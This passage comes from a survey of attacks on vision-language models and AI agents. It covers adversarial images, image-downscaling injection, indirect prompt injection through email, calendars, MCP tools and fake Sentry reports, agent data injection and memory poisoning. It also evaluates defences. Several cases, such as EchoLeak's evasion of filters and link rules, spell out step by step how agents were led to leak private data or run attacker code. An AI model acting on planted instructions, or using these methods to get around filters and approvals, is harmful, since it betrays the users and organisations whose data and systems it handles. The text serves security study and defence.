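| Carlini and colleagues | Mini GPT-4 (two versions), LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter | An answer that starts with a chosen toxic phrase | 100% success on every model |
| Qi and colleagues | MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP, LLaVA | Compliance with harmful requests | On MiniGPT-4, compliance with requests for attacks on identity groups rose from 26.2% to 61.5% at ε = 16/255 and to 78.5% with no limit |
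| Bailey and colleagues | LLaVA | A fixed sentence; a leak of the user's text; a jailbreak; belief in a false fact | 99%, 73%, 92% and 5% at ε = 8/255 |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | LLaVA, PandaGPT | A phishing message, or obedience to a planted instruction for the rest of the conversation | Working examples, no success rates |

Carlini and colleagues tested whether safety training withstands a determined attacker. Text attacks with 30 adjustable tokens succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, the only one of their three text models with safety training. Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak. To find out which, the researchers built test cases on an older model, GPT-2, using brute force to ensure that each had a successful input. The better attack solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could adjust ten times as many tokens. The attacks were therefore weak, and their failure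 on Vicuna was little evidence of its robustness. Attacks using images did not have this weakness, and each needed at most 500 rounds.

The paper also calls LLaVA ten times as vulnerable as the other models, but its table shows a smaller gap. The average change needed for LLaVA was a third to a fifth of the size needed for the others.

The experiment by Qi and colleagues is best known for how widely one picture affected a model's answers. They optimised the picture to make 66 derogatory sentences likely, then paired it with 40 harmful requests, most of which had little to do with those sentences. MiniGPT-4's compliance with requests about violence and crime rose from 50.1% with a harmless picture to as much as 87.3%. The model already complied with half of these requests without the attack, so the attack defeated rather weak safety training.

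Bailey and colleagues considered a malicious third party, such as someone who puts a doctored picture on a website and waits for an AI assistant to load it. Their fixed sentence appeared in 94% of answers at ε = 4/255 and in none at 2/255. To test the false fact, they asked questions whose answers depend on whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or Rome. The picture got the model to place it in Rome 85% of the time with no limit on the changes, but only 5% at ε = 8/255. The abstract correctly claims over 80% success for every type of attack, but the false-fact attack reaches that rate only when the attacker doesn't try to hide the changes.

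They also tried patches, which are relevant to screen-operating agents because an advertiser controls only part of a screen. A 60 × 60 pixel patch in a fixed position, covering about 7% of the image, made the model output the fixed sentence 95% of the time but leak the user's text in only 4% of cases. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the image to reach 98% for the fixed sentence. A small advertisement on a page with a shifting layout would have been an ineffective way to attack this model.

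Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a perturbation can affect a whole conversation. Their altered picture made the model include the planted instruction in its first answer. A chatbot feeds its earlier answers back into the model with each new question, so the instruction stayed in the model's input and the model kept following it. Their examples show that the attack is feasible, but a victim might notice it, because the instruction was visible in the first answer and the researchers set no limit on how much the picture could be changed.

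Cleaning the picture first can weaken a perturbation. Qi and colleagues added noise to their pictures and then restored them with an image generator. At the middle noise level, the share of toxic answers under the ε = 16/255 attack fell from 53.6% to 37.5%, close to the 34.8% for a harmless picture. Bailey and colleagues tried random noise and JPEG compression, but their moving patches still worked at high levels of both, even though they hadn't designed the patches to survive either. An attacker who did might do better. They were also pessimistic about a general defense, noting that on a standard test for image classifiers, at ε = 8/255, the best accuracy under attack had risen only from 65.88% to 70.69% in almost three years.

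### Why safety training on text may not carry over

A model learns from examples to refuse harmful requests. If all the examples are text, training covers only the sequences of embeddings that text can produce. An image can produce sequences that no text would, and the model may not have learned to refuse harmful requests in that form.

*Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) exploited this gap with access only to the vision encoder. The attack altered harmless-looking pictures so that the encoder represented them much as it would forbidden content. It bypassed the safety training of several models with a high success rate. Developers often reuse public encoders, so keeping the language model secret may offer less protection than it seems to.

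Adding vision can also weaken the safety training a model already had. LLaVA complied with 4% of harmful requests when Bailey and colleagues showed it an unmodified picture of the Eiffel Tower. They suspect that further training with images undid some of the original safety training, but the effect is small and they didn't test this explanation.

Developers might reduce these weaknesses by including pictures and recordings in safety training, but the 2023 results don't show how well a model trained that way would resist attacks. Perturbations would probably remain a problem, because they also fool image classifiers, which have no safety training to bypass.

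### Whether perturbations work on other models

Many people use models whose weights are secret. To attack one with a perturbation, an attacker has to optimise the picture on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning it also works on the target. Text jailbreaks have transferred from open models to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, and perturbations have transferred between image classifiers, so there was good reason to expect these pictures to transfer too.

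The largest test, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), found instead that a picture optimised to jailbreak one model had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. The researchers used more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. They optimised pictures to get answers that were both harmful and useful, and used Claude 3 Opus to score the results. A picture always worked on the model it was made for. Optimising a picture on eight models at once took about as many steps as on one, and the picture worked on all eight but still failed on a ninth.

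They then made the task easier by using close relatives of the attacked model. The score was about 87.5% on the attacked model itself. On models with the same starting point and some additional training data, it rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The effect weakened the longer a model trained. Pictures optimised on eight close relatives nearly reached the maximum score on most targets, but not on one trained in two stages.

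Bailey and colleagues had seen the same pattern on a smaller scale. A picture they optimised on two models produced the fixed sentence 99.8% of the time on one and 80.6% on the other, but never on a third. Qi and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because their pictures raised the share of toxic answers on models they hadn't attacked. Pictures made on MiniGPT-4 raised it from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP and from 9.2% to 17.9% on LLaVA. But they reported the strongest of four pictures for each pair of models. Toxic answers are also easier to produce than answers that would help someone do harm, and a picture can make them more common without giving the attacker control of the model.

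Schaeffer and colleagues tested only open models and explicitly don't claim that transfer attacks are impossible. Their results still suggest that a secret, independently trained model is much harder to attack this way than an open one. The results are less reassuring for a company that lightly retrains a public model and keeps the new version private, since an attacker can train similar models from the same public one.

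Readable text seems more likely to work for an attacker who can't inspect the target. Researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, combined text with perturbations. They started with pictures of text that was too degraded for the target to read, or whose instructions it refused. They then made small changes to each picture so that several public embedding models would represent it more like the words it contained. This required no access to the target. The changes could make the words readable again and, depending on the target's safety training, could also help the attack get past a refusal. This is compatible with the results of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose pictures didn't have to resemble text. Separately trained models have all learned to read the same alphabet, but there is little reason to expect them to respond the same way to an arbitrary pattern.

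### When the user and the model see different pictures

The attack that Trail of Bits published in August 2025 doesn't need the model's weights. Many products shrink large pictures before passing them to the model, and the attacker designs a picture so that an instruction appears only in the smaller version.

The simplest way to shrink a picture is to keep some pixels and discard the rest. Software that reduces an image from 1344 × 1344 pixels to 336 × 336 this way keeps one pixel in sixteen. An attacker who controls the kept pixels decides what the small picture shows and can use the rest to make the large one look harmless. More sophisticated software computes each new pixel as a weighted average. The bicubic method averages a block of 4 × 4 pixels and gives some much more weight than others. Trail of Bits chose pictures with large dark areas and adjusted the most heavily weighted pixels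 there. When the software shrank the picture, the background turned red and the instruction stayed black.

The attacker has to know which shrinking method the product uses, and the same method can differ from one software library to another. Trail of Bits identified the method by submitting test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and studying the distortions. The resulting attacks worked on Google's Gemini CLI (a command-line tool), Gemini's website and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the original picture while the model received the shrunken one.

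In the main demonstration, a user uploads a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, and the agent sends data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The agent didn't ask for confirmation because the researchers had connected it to the automation service Zapier with default settings that approved every tool call. The same words in plain view would have caused the same leak, but the user could have noticed them.

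By the three questions for a new class, the downscaling attack is prompt injection by a new route, combined with an ordinary flaw in how a product handles pictures. The picture-handling flaw has good fixes. Trail of Bits advises developers to limit upload size instead of shrinking pictures, or else to show the user exactly what the model receives. Switching to another shrinking method is less reliable, since attackers can adapt to that too. For the prompt injection, Trail of Bits advises requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action.

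### Sound, video and robots

The optimisation problem is the same for sound, except that x is a list of sound levels. At 16,000 measurements per second, a common rate for speech, a ten-second clip has 160,000 adjustable values. Bagdasaryan and colleagues altered one recording so that PandaGPT answered a question about it with a phishing message, and another so that the model kept mentioning Italy. Both examples used the same small model. The attack on Google Assistant used a picture, so it isn't evidence about spoken commands.

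Processing can also change audio recordings before they reach the model. The abstract of a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, lists audio transformations among the processing steps that an attacker could exploit, but gives no success rates for them.

Video can carry attacks through its pictures, its sound and the way a product selects frames. A minute of video at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 frames, and a product may pass only some of them to the model. If one of the selected frames contains an instruction, the model receives a clear still image of something that was on the viewer's screen for a thirtieth of a second. None of the four experiments of 2023 tested video, so this is an inference from how such systems work.

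A robot with a camera takes its surroundings as input, so anyone who can put up a poster or leave a note on a box can place text in front of the model. OpenAI's photographs of handwritten notes suggest that this needs no special equipment. Telling the robot to ignore all writing would be a poor defence, since it may need to obey a sign that a corridor is closed. Perturbations are less clearly a threat. A change of 8/255 would probably be lost through printing, changing light and camera movement, and the patches that withstood noise in experiments by Bailey and colleagues were large and conspicuous.

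*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and identified the security of embodied agents, those that act through a physical body, such as robots, as a significant research gap. About two thirds of the papers dealt with attacks on an agent's inputs, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and perturbations.

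### Evidence of real use

Researchers carried out all the attacks described above. Trail of Bits came closest to real use because it targeted products already available to the public, but the company staged the theft of calendar data itself, so the attack has been demonstrated but not shown to be in criminal use. In a heading about attacks, OpenAI's 2021 article uses "in the wild" to refer to photographs of handwritten notes rather than digitally edited images, and it reports no attacker.

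Hossain and colleagues also scored the papers they reviewed on four qualities. Real-world applicability scored lowest, averaging 2.9 out of 5, while clarity about the assumed attacker scored 4.1. These scores are the reviewers' own judgments, but they fit the 2023 experiments, whose descriptions give the attacker's access precisely but include little about how a doctored picture would reach a victim.

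Criminals may not need pictures while planted text still works on so many systems. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed. An operator who keeps only the text of conversations has no record of what a picture contained, and one who keeps the original upload could inspect it after a downscaling attack and find nothing wrong. To investigate these attacks, the operator needs the picture exactly as the model received it.

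## Attacks through tools, web pages and connected services

A planted instruction in a web page can make a chatbot give a wrong answer. If the model can also read a mailbox and send messages, a similar instruction can make it forward someone's mail. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection and of what changes once a model can operate other software. Until then, most people who studied prompt injection had assumed the attacker was the user.

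They grouped attacks by the attacker's goal, so that the grouping would still apply when techniques changed. The groups are theft of information, fraud, intrusion into other systems, malware, manipulated content and making a service unusable. An attacker can put an instruction on a web page and wait for a search to find it, email it to someone whose assistant reads incoming mail, or trick a user into pasting it. A short instruction can also tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

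Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built on GPT-4. Often the attacker only had to state a goal and the model generated the details, for instance by making up search queries to support a false claim. They also warned that a planted instruction could spread as a worm, with each email assistant that reads it sending copies to other people's assistants. Their demonstrations are single examples, so they don't show how often such attacks would have worked.

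*ECLIPSE* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents that carry out long tasks, points out that a planted instruction can also become part of an agent's plan and affect a whole series of actions. The paper cites a benchmark in which planted text got agents to call tools of the attacker's choice.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

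- The agent can read private data.
- Text or images from an attacker can reach the model.
- The agent can send data to a place where the attacker can collect it.

Removing any one of the three stops the theft. Without private data, the attacker has nothing worth taking. Without outside content, the attacker can't give the model an instruction. Without a way to send data out, the model may follow the instruction and gather the user's passwords, but the attacker never receives them.

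The hypothetical mail assistant could read private mail from the start, and anyone could write to it. But it answered only in plain text, so an attacker couldn't get the mail out until a later version could send messages and open web addresses.

Which condition to remove depends on the task. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of a coding agent that reviews a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program. If the request comes from a stranger, the agent has to read outside content to do its job. The operator can instead keep passwords and keys where the agent can't read them, or cut off its network access.

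A route for sending out stolen data can be hard to recognise. Loading an image is enough, and so was the harmless-looking `ping` command in Claude Code. Willison listed 17 products and features in which researchers had found this kind of flaw, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to three cases in the weeks before June 2025. Suppliers fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the route. The model is still as likely to follow planted instructions, so data can be stolen again if someone finds another route or the supplier adds one.

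These conditions apply only to theft. An attacker who wants an agent to delete files or buy something needs neither private data nor a way to send it. Some useful agents also have to meet all three conditions, and researchers at Meta proposed an "Agents Rule of Two" for this problem. According to AgentWiki, the rule lets an agent meet at most two of the conditions in a session, and an agent that needs all three must not operate autonomously.

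### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, told Microsoft that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot send out an organisation's private data. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the attack worked:

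1. Copilot reads an email only if its search finds the email relevant to the user's question. The researchers wrote a long email with sections on many ordinary workplace topics and repeated the instructions in each, so that it would match many different questions.
2. Microsoft had a filter to detect planted instructions. The researchers addressed the email to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the filter let it through.
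3. The instructions asked for the most sensitive information available, added to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot could draw on the chat so far and on whatever its search had found.
4. Copilot deleted outside links from its answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them. The researchers used a less common one.
5. A link still needs a click, so they had Copilot present the address as an image, which the browser loads automatically. The browser accepted images only from approved sites. One of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other web addresses on request, and the service contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

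The email also asked its reader not to mention it, which kept Copilot from citing it as a source.

"Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though the attack still assumed that the victim would use Copilot (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025).

The attack needed all three conditions. If Copilot had left mail from outsiders out of its search, the instructions would never have reached the model. If it had lacked access to sensitive files and chats, there would have been little to steal. A better link filter or a stricter list of allowed image sites would have blocked this route for sending data out. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the public learned of it on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping the unusual links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and reportedly gave customers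 options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Microsoft knew of no customers harmed by the flaw.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a product in real use, and say that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical. Willison, writing on the day of the disclosure, described it as an extended variant of an attack he already knew from a dozen products, which he listed. His list makes Reddy and Gujral's claim hard to accept as stated. Ravia makes a narrower and more convincing claim that in earlier attacks, either the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious content or the attacker could take only certain data.

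Even ratings of the flaw's severity differ. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high).

An attacker can get an instruction past an input filter by rewording it, as in EchoLeak, or by disguising the text. Researchers at Salt Labs sent a hidden instruction to Manus, an agent connected to Gmail, and its filter caught the plain version. They then encoded harmless program code in an unusual way. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus decoded the text, ran the code and only then warned the user. This attack no longer works, but a filter that checks text as it arrives will generally struggle with text whose meaning becomes clear only later.

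### A calendar as the way out

A flaw in Google's Gemini, which Miggo Security disclosed in January 2026, met the same conditions in fewer steps. The news site The Hacker News describes an attacker who sends a calendar invitation with an instruction in its description. Gemini reads the invitation only when the user asks an ordinary question about the week's meetings. It then summarises the user's private meetings on a certain day, writes the summary into a new calendar event and gives the user a harmless answer. In many company calendars, the attacker could see the new event. Google confirmed and fixed the flaw, according to SecurityWeek.

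In both cases an outsider's message took effect only when the user asked an innocent question. But the EchoLeak researchers had to get data past a link filter and a list of approved sites, while the calendar attack used a normal feature of the product, so a rule against outside links wouldn't have stopped it. A useful rule would require checking who can see an event before Gemini writes private information into it. The same is true of any form, log or file that a model can write to and an outsider can read.

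Where the data leaves from also affects who can notice the theft. In ShadowLeak, another attack from 2025, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it out by visiting a web address that contained the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the service's own computers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. The paper treats the attack as a demonstration and found no sign of a campaign against real victims.

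### What MCP servers add

A user can connect an agent to MCP servers from several suppliers. Willison worries that this can lead people to meet all three conditions by accident. One server may give access to private files, another may fetch web pages and a third may send messages. Each supplier can secure its own product, but only the user knows which servers are being used together.

MCP servers also introduce three kinds of flaw that people often treat as one: harmful tool descriptions, harmful tool results and command injection in the server's own code.

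A tool description tells the model what a tool does and how to use it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that these descriptions typically go into the system prompt, alongside the developer's instructions. A dishonest supplier of a currency converter could therefore add an instruction to read a private file before every conversion and include its contents in the request. The model receives that instruction at the start of a session, so it might act on it even if the user never converts any money. To prevent this, someone has to read the full description before connecting the tool's server, keep a copy, and block any changed version until someone has read that too.

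This precaution does nothing about harmful tool results, because they can come from a server that isn't malicious. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that a stranger could get an agent to leak the contents of a private repository by posting an issue (a public bug report or request) on GitHub. GitHub's official server only passed on what the stranger had written. The operator needs to treat every result that may contain a stranger's text as outside content. Limiting the agent's access to the repository it was working on would also have stopped it from reading the private one.

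Command injection occurs when a server's programmer handles input incorrectly. Suppose a server converts documents by adding a file name to a command that the operating system then runs. If the "file name" contains a character that begins a second command, the operating system runs that command too. The established remedy is to pass the name separately from the command, much as a parameterised query does with typed text. This works even if an attacker completely controls the model's output, so command injection in an MCP server, like Langroid's flaw, is an old kind of flaw that attackers can now reach through a model. The remedy doesn't change how the model responds to a harmful description or result.

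### Agentjacking

In June 2026 the company Tenet Security published an attack it called agentjacking, which works through tool results. The attack used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in their code so that visitors' browsers can send reports. Anyone who finds the key can submit a false report, though they can't use it to read reports.

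The attacker writes a false error report with a section that looks like Sentry's advice on fixing the problem. Later, a developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors. The agent gets the report through Sentry's MCP server, treats the advice as genuine and runs the command it contains. The command installs a package the attacker has published, and the package runs with the developer's permissions. It could then read passwords and keys for cloud services and source code.

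All the figures here come from Tenet, which sells security for AI agents and released a tool against this attack. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports 2,388 exposed organisations and more than 100 cases in which an agent acted on a false report. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that the attack succeeded 85% of the time on the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, a rate The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes to controlled tests. The attack also worked when the prompt told the agent to ignore untrusted data.

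The 2,388 organisations had a public key that accepted false reports. They were in danger only if one of their developers had also connected an agent to Sentry and let it run commands, which the key alone doesn't show. The hundred or so successful cases are better evidence, because they include agents at real organisations. According to HEAL Security, the agents sent limited diagnostic data to a Tenet server, marked as a security scan. Tenet planted the reports itself, so these cases are research and not attacks in the wild, although Tenet's own text uses that phrase.

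SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* recounts that Sentry learned of the attack on 3 June, six days before publication, and added a content filter. The filter can block wording it recognises, but it can't protect an agent that reads bug reports from another service. Sentry also can't easily reject every report that contains advice, because legitimate error messages may contain advice too.

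Tenet presents agentjacking as a new class of attack, but the same post says that the innovation is "not a novel exploit" but how easily and widely the attack works. The answers to the three questions support the second description. The exploit needs the model, and a text-only chatbot has neither the connection to Sentry nor the ability to run commands. This fits Tenet's claim, reported in CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack*, that the attack is unique to coding agents. But it calls for the same remedies as the GitHub attack of 2025. If the agent runs in an isolated environment, without passwords and with little network access, the attacker's package has very little to steal. Agentjacking therefore belongs under prompt injection, with a note that it arrives through tool results.

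### Agent data injection

A month later, Choi and colleagues described agent data injection, in which the agent keeps working on the user's task but relies on facts the attacker has forged.

When an agent reads an email, the mail service supplies some of the data, such as the sender's address, and the sender writes the rest. Punctuation marks show where each field begins and ends. An attacker can write the body of an email so that part of it looks like a second email from the user's colleague. Ordinary software still reads it as one email, because it follows strict rules about which marks separate fields. A language model infers the boundaries from the whole text, and it may treat the imitation as a real email.

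The paper expresses the difference from a planted instruction in a formula. In slightly simplified notation:

> Planted instruction: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)
>
> Agent data injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

- **I** is the instructions from the developer and the user.
- **T** is trusted data, such as a sender's address supplied by the mail service.
- **U** is untrusted data, such as the body of an email.
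- **A** is the attacker's text, which always arrives as part of U.
- **≈** means that the model produces nearly the same output in both cases.

A planted instruction works if the model treats A as if it were part of I, whereas in agent data injection the model treats A as if it were part of T.

Choi and colleagues built three attacks on products that people use. The first targeted Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, which can all operate web pages. These agents number the buttons on a page in order, so an attacker can predict the number of the "Buy Now" button. The attacker posts a product review containing a fake "Read More" button with the same number. When the agent tries to read more reviews, it buys the product instead.

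The other two attacks worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, the user asks the agent to apply a fix that a project's maintainer recommended, and a stranger posts a comment that imitates one by the maintainer. In the other, a stranger proposes a malicious change to a program and adds a description that imitates the record of a completed code check. The agent acts as if it had already seen the code, judges it harmless and merges the change.

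To measure the weakness in the models themselves, the researchers tested six models from the second half of 2025 with 157 cases. They asked the models simple questions about data such as emails, calendars and web pages, and counted an attack as successful if the model returned the attacker's data. Attacks succeeded between 31.3% and 43.3% of the time on JSON, a common format for structured data, and between 33.3% and 100% of the time on web pages. The web page figures are imprecise because they are all consistent with a set of only 15 attacks, in which a single attack changes the result by almost seven percentage points.

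The imitation didn't have to be exact. On GPT-5.2, attacks on JSON succeeded 41.8% of the time with an escaped quotation mark, which software marks as ordinary text, and 38.8% with a dollar sign. Completeness mattered more, since attacks that inserted stray fields instead of a whole false object succeeded at most 20% of the time.

The researchers then tested complete agents, using GPT-5.2 and simulated tasks from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for prompt injection. They ran 108 agent data injections against several defences:

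| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the task before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random tags | Adds an unpredictable tag to each field name | 28.7% |
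| CaMeL, no policy | Has a separate model without tools process outside data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also labels data by origin and restricts its use | 23.1% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against a set of rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influences between data | 0% |

For comparison, 935 planted instructions from the original benchmark succeeded in only 0.2% of cases, even without an added defence. This doesn't show that the model's training has solved the older problem, because the instructions were a fixed, published set that nobody had adapted to GPT-5.2. Tenet's attack succeeded far more often in the same year, using advice written to fit the task and made to look like Sentry's own. Tenet's advice also resembles the comment forged to look like a maintainer's, so planted instructions can't always be clearly distinguished from forged facts.

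Agent data injection has a stronger claim to be a new class than agentjacking. It works only against a model, because ordinary software would read the forged fields and records as plain text. It also needs an agent, because a text-only chatbot has no sender fields or records of tool use to forge. Known defenses work poorly against it. Escaping punctuation helps against older injection attacks, but here the model still mistakes the escaped marks for real ones. Deleting the suspicious characters lowered the attack's success rate on JSON to 3% or less, but the models then got many ordinary questions wrong because links and file paths in the data had lost characters. Separating instructions from data doesn't help either, because the forged content is itself data.

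Choi and colleagues treat it as a category of indirect prompt injection, since the attacker delivers it in the same way. It seems sensible to follow them and give it its own entry under that heading, because a developer has to look for a different mistake and fix it differently.

According to The Hacker News, nobody has publicly reported a real attack of this kind. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed that the attack is valid, but Choi told the site that the researchers hadn't heard of any fix, finished or planned. An attacker needs to know the format in which the agent receives its data. The attacker can find this format by inspecting the software if it runs on the user's computer. The researchers used jailbreaks to get the models to reveal formats used only on a supplier's servers.

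### Separating trusted from untrusted data

The simplest successful defence already existed in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. The false-button attack failed there because Atlas gives each button a random label, so the attacker can't predict which label to copy. In the tests on web pages, random labels reduced the attack's success rate to zero unless the attacker guessed the label, in which case it was between 60% and 100%.

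Random tags on field names also helped protect full agents, which finished 83.3% of ordinary tasks with the tags and 86.5% without them. The attacks that got through mostly added a false item to a list. For example, an agent adding up all of a user's payments may include a false one without looking at the tag. The method also doesn't work for free text, which has no field names to tag.

Tracking the origin of all data is more thorough. Software labels each piece of data with its source and blocks any action based on data from a source the rules don't allow. CaMeL's strict version stopped every attack in the test this way, but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks. The normal version let some attacks through, partly because a programming error lost some labels, which the researchers reported to CaMeL's developers. A company might accept the strict version's low completion rate for making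 payments, but an assistant that limited would be of little use for reading mail.

Separating instructions from data involves similar trade-offs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of defences, describes one approach that processes outside content in a separate context with no access to the agent's instructions. This is effective but makes it harder for the agent to combine information from several sources. The review adds that studies of such defences are hard to compare because they use different agents, attacks and measures of success.

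### Approval prompts and permissions

Many agents ask the user before doing something risky. If the user reads the request, this can stop a visibly wrong action, such as sending a password to a stranger, but people who see many requests tend to stop reading them. Even a careful user can't judge a request that leaves out the relevant fact. Claude in Chrome, for example, asked for permission to click without saying which button it meant. The coding agents explained their commands, but based the explanations on the forged comment or record, so a dangerous step looked routine.

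AlignmentCheck, an automatic check, had the same trouble. It flagged 14 of the 108 agent data injections for human review, but identified the injected data as the cause in only one of those 14. In the other 13, the reviewer would have received a misleading explanation.

A flaw in the code editor Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, gave attackers another way around approval. Cursor ran some basic commands without asking the user. An attacker could plant text that made Cursor use those commands to change the settings of the developer's other tools. A normally harmless command that the user approved could then run the attacker's code.

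A more useful approval prompt would show the exact button, command or recipient, and would get the source of a recommendation from the service rather than the model. That would help against a comment forged to look like a maintainer's. It wouldn't have helped with Cursor, because the command on the screen was accurate.

Limiting permissions doesn't depend on the user paying attention, and it restricts the damage even when the model is fooled. Cline, a coding tool, had a bot that sorted GitHub issues. AgentWiki describes how text planted in an issue's title led to the theft of the credentials for publishing Cline's software, and then to the release of a malicious package. The bot didn't need those credentials to sort issues, so keeping them entirely separate from its environment could have prevented the release.

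Actions that the agent needs for its work are harder to restrict. Progent let through 22.2% of the agent data injections because its rules didn't always cover the details that the attacker had changed. A rule for payments can require that the user has paid the recipient before. In the Gemini calendar attack, a rule that merely allowed the assistant to create events would also have allowed the theft.

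## Attacks through memory, add-on skills and other agents

Memory lets a planted instruction outlast the session in which an agent read it. Skills and instruction files add somebody else's text to the model's context as if the user had approved it, and messages between agents let an instruction spread from one agent to another.

### From one email to next month's invoices

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. If an agent without memory believes the email, it might leak one invoice. An agent with memory may store the claim as a user preference and leak every invoice from then on.

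Such an attack has three stages, which *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measures separately. First, the system has to store the false note. In some products the model saves the note by calling a memory tool, while in others a separate program reads the conversation and selects what to keep. Second, a later session has to retrieve the note. Many systems pick the notes whose embeddings are closest to the user's new request, so an attacker can make retrieval more likely by wording the note like the requests it is meant to affect. Third, the model has to act on the note. The attacker needs no access to the memory and takes no part in the later session.

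Suppose the mail assistant from the earlier example reads the email on 3 March and forwards an invoice on 2 April. Someone investigating the April session will find a genuine request from the user, a stored note about where invoices go, and an outgoing message that matches the note. None of these looks like a stranger's text. To find the cause, the investigator must know which session produced the note and what the assistant was reading at the time. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own computers, kept no such record when MITRE (2026) examined it. Its memory stored web text, the user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, without trust levels or expiry dates.

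Searching the memory for the attacker's wording may not help, because many memory systems summarise or merge what they store. Yang and colleagues therefore look for reworded and partial traces as well as exact ones. They also distinguish an original note that survives from copies that appear later. If an attacker's note leads an agent to forward an invoice, the agent may record this as something the user wanted, and that second note remains after the first is deleted.

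Some planted text works only as long as searches keep retrieving it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which tabulates studies and incidents up to January 2026, lists EchoLeak in this group and lists other attacks, such as the Zombie Agent attack on ChatGPT, as persisting independently of retrieval. These are worse for the victim because they don't depend on what the user asks.

### Poisoning a shared memory

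*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack on an agent whose users all share one memory. The attacker is an ordinary user and doesn't need to plant a web page. The agent stores past questions with the reasoning that answered them, and shows the model the most similar cases when a new question arrives.

In the medical version, the attacker asks about patient A and adds a false claim that A's data is now under patient B. The model reasons from that claim, and the agent stores the result. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the claim, while the model copies its reasoning from the cases already in memory. Eventually the memory contains ordinary-looking questions about A, each paired with reasoning that switches to B. When someone later asks for A's prescription, the agent may retrieve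 these cases and return B's prescription instead.

Dong and colleagues tested a medical-records agent with two hospital databases, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o as the models, for six set-ups in all, and tested nine pairs of a victim term and a substitute in each. For each pair, they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones from other users, then asked 10 or 30 new questions about the victim term. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions planted the intended reasoning, and 76.8% of the test questions then triggered it. The second figure ranged from 57.0% on one hospital database to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

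The memories started out empty or with only four records, which helped the attacker. In a smaller test, raising the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate on the weaker hospital database from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the rate stayed above 80% on the other database and the shopping agent. Many thousands of genuine records might dilute the attack, depending on how closely they resemble the victim's questions.

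Detection worked only when the defender knew what to look for. With a prompt written for the medical agent, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 attack questions on one database, but the same prompt caught none of the 135 on the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 53 of the shopping agent's attack questions, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless medical questions. Giving each user a separate memory would block the attack as tested. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could hijack the victim's account, but hijacking an account is much harder than asking questions.

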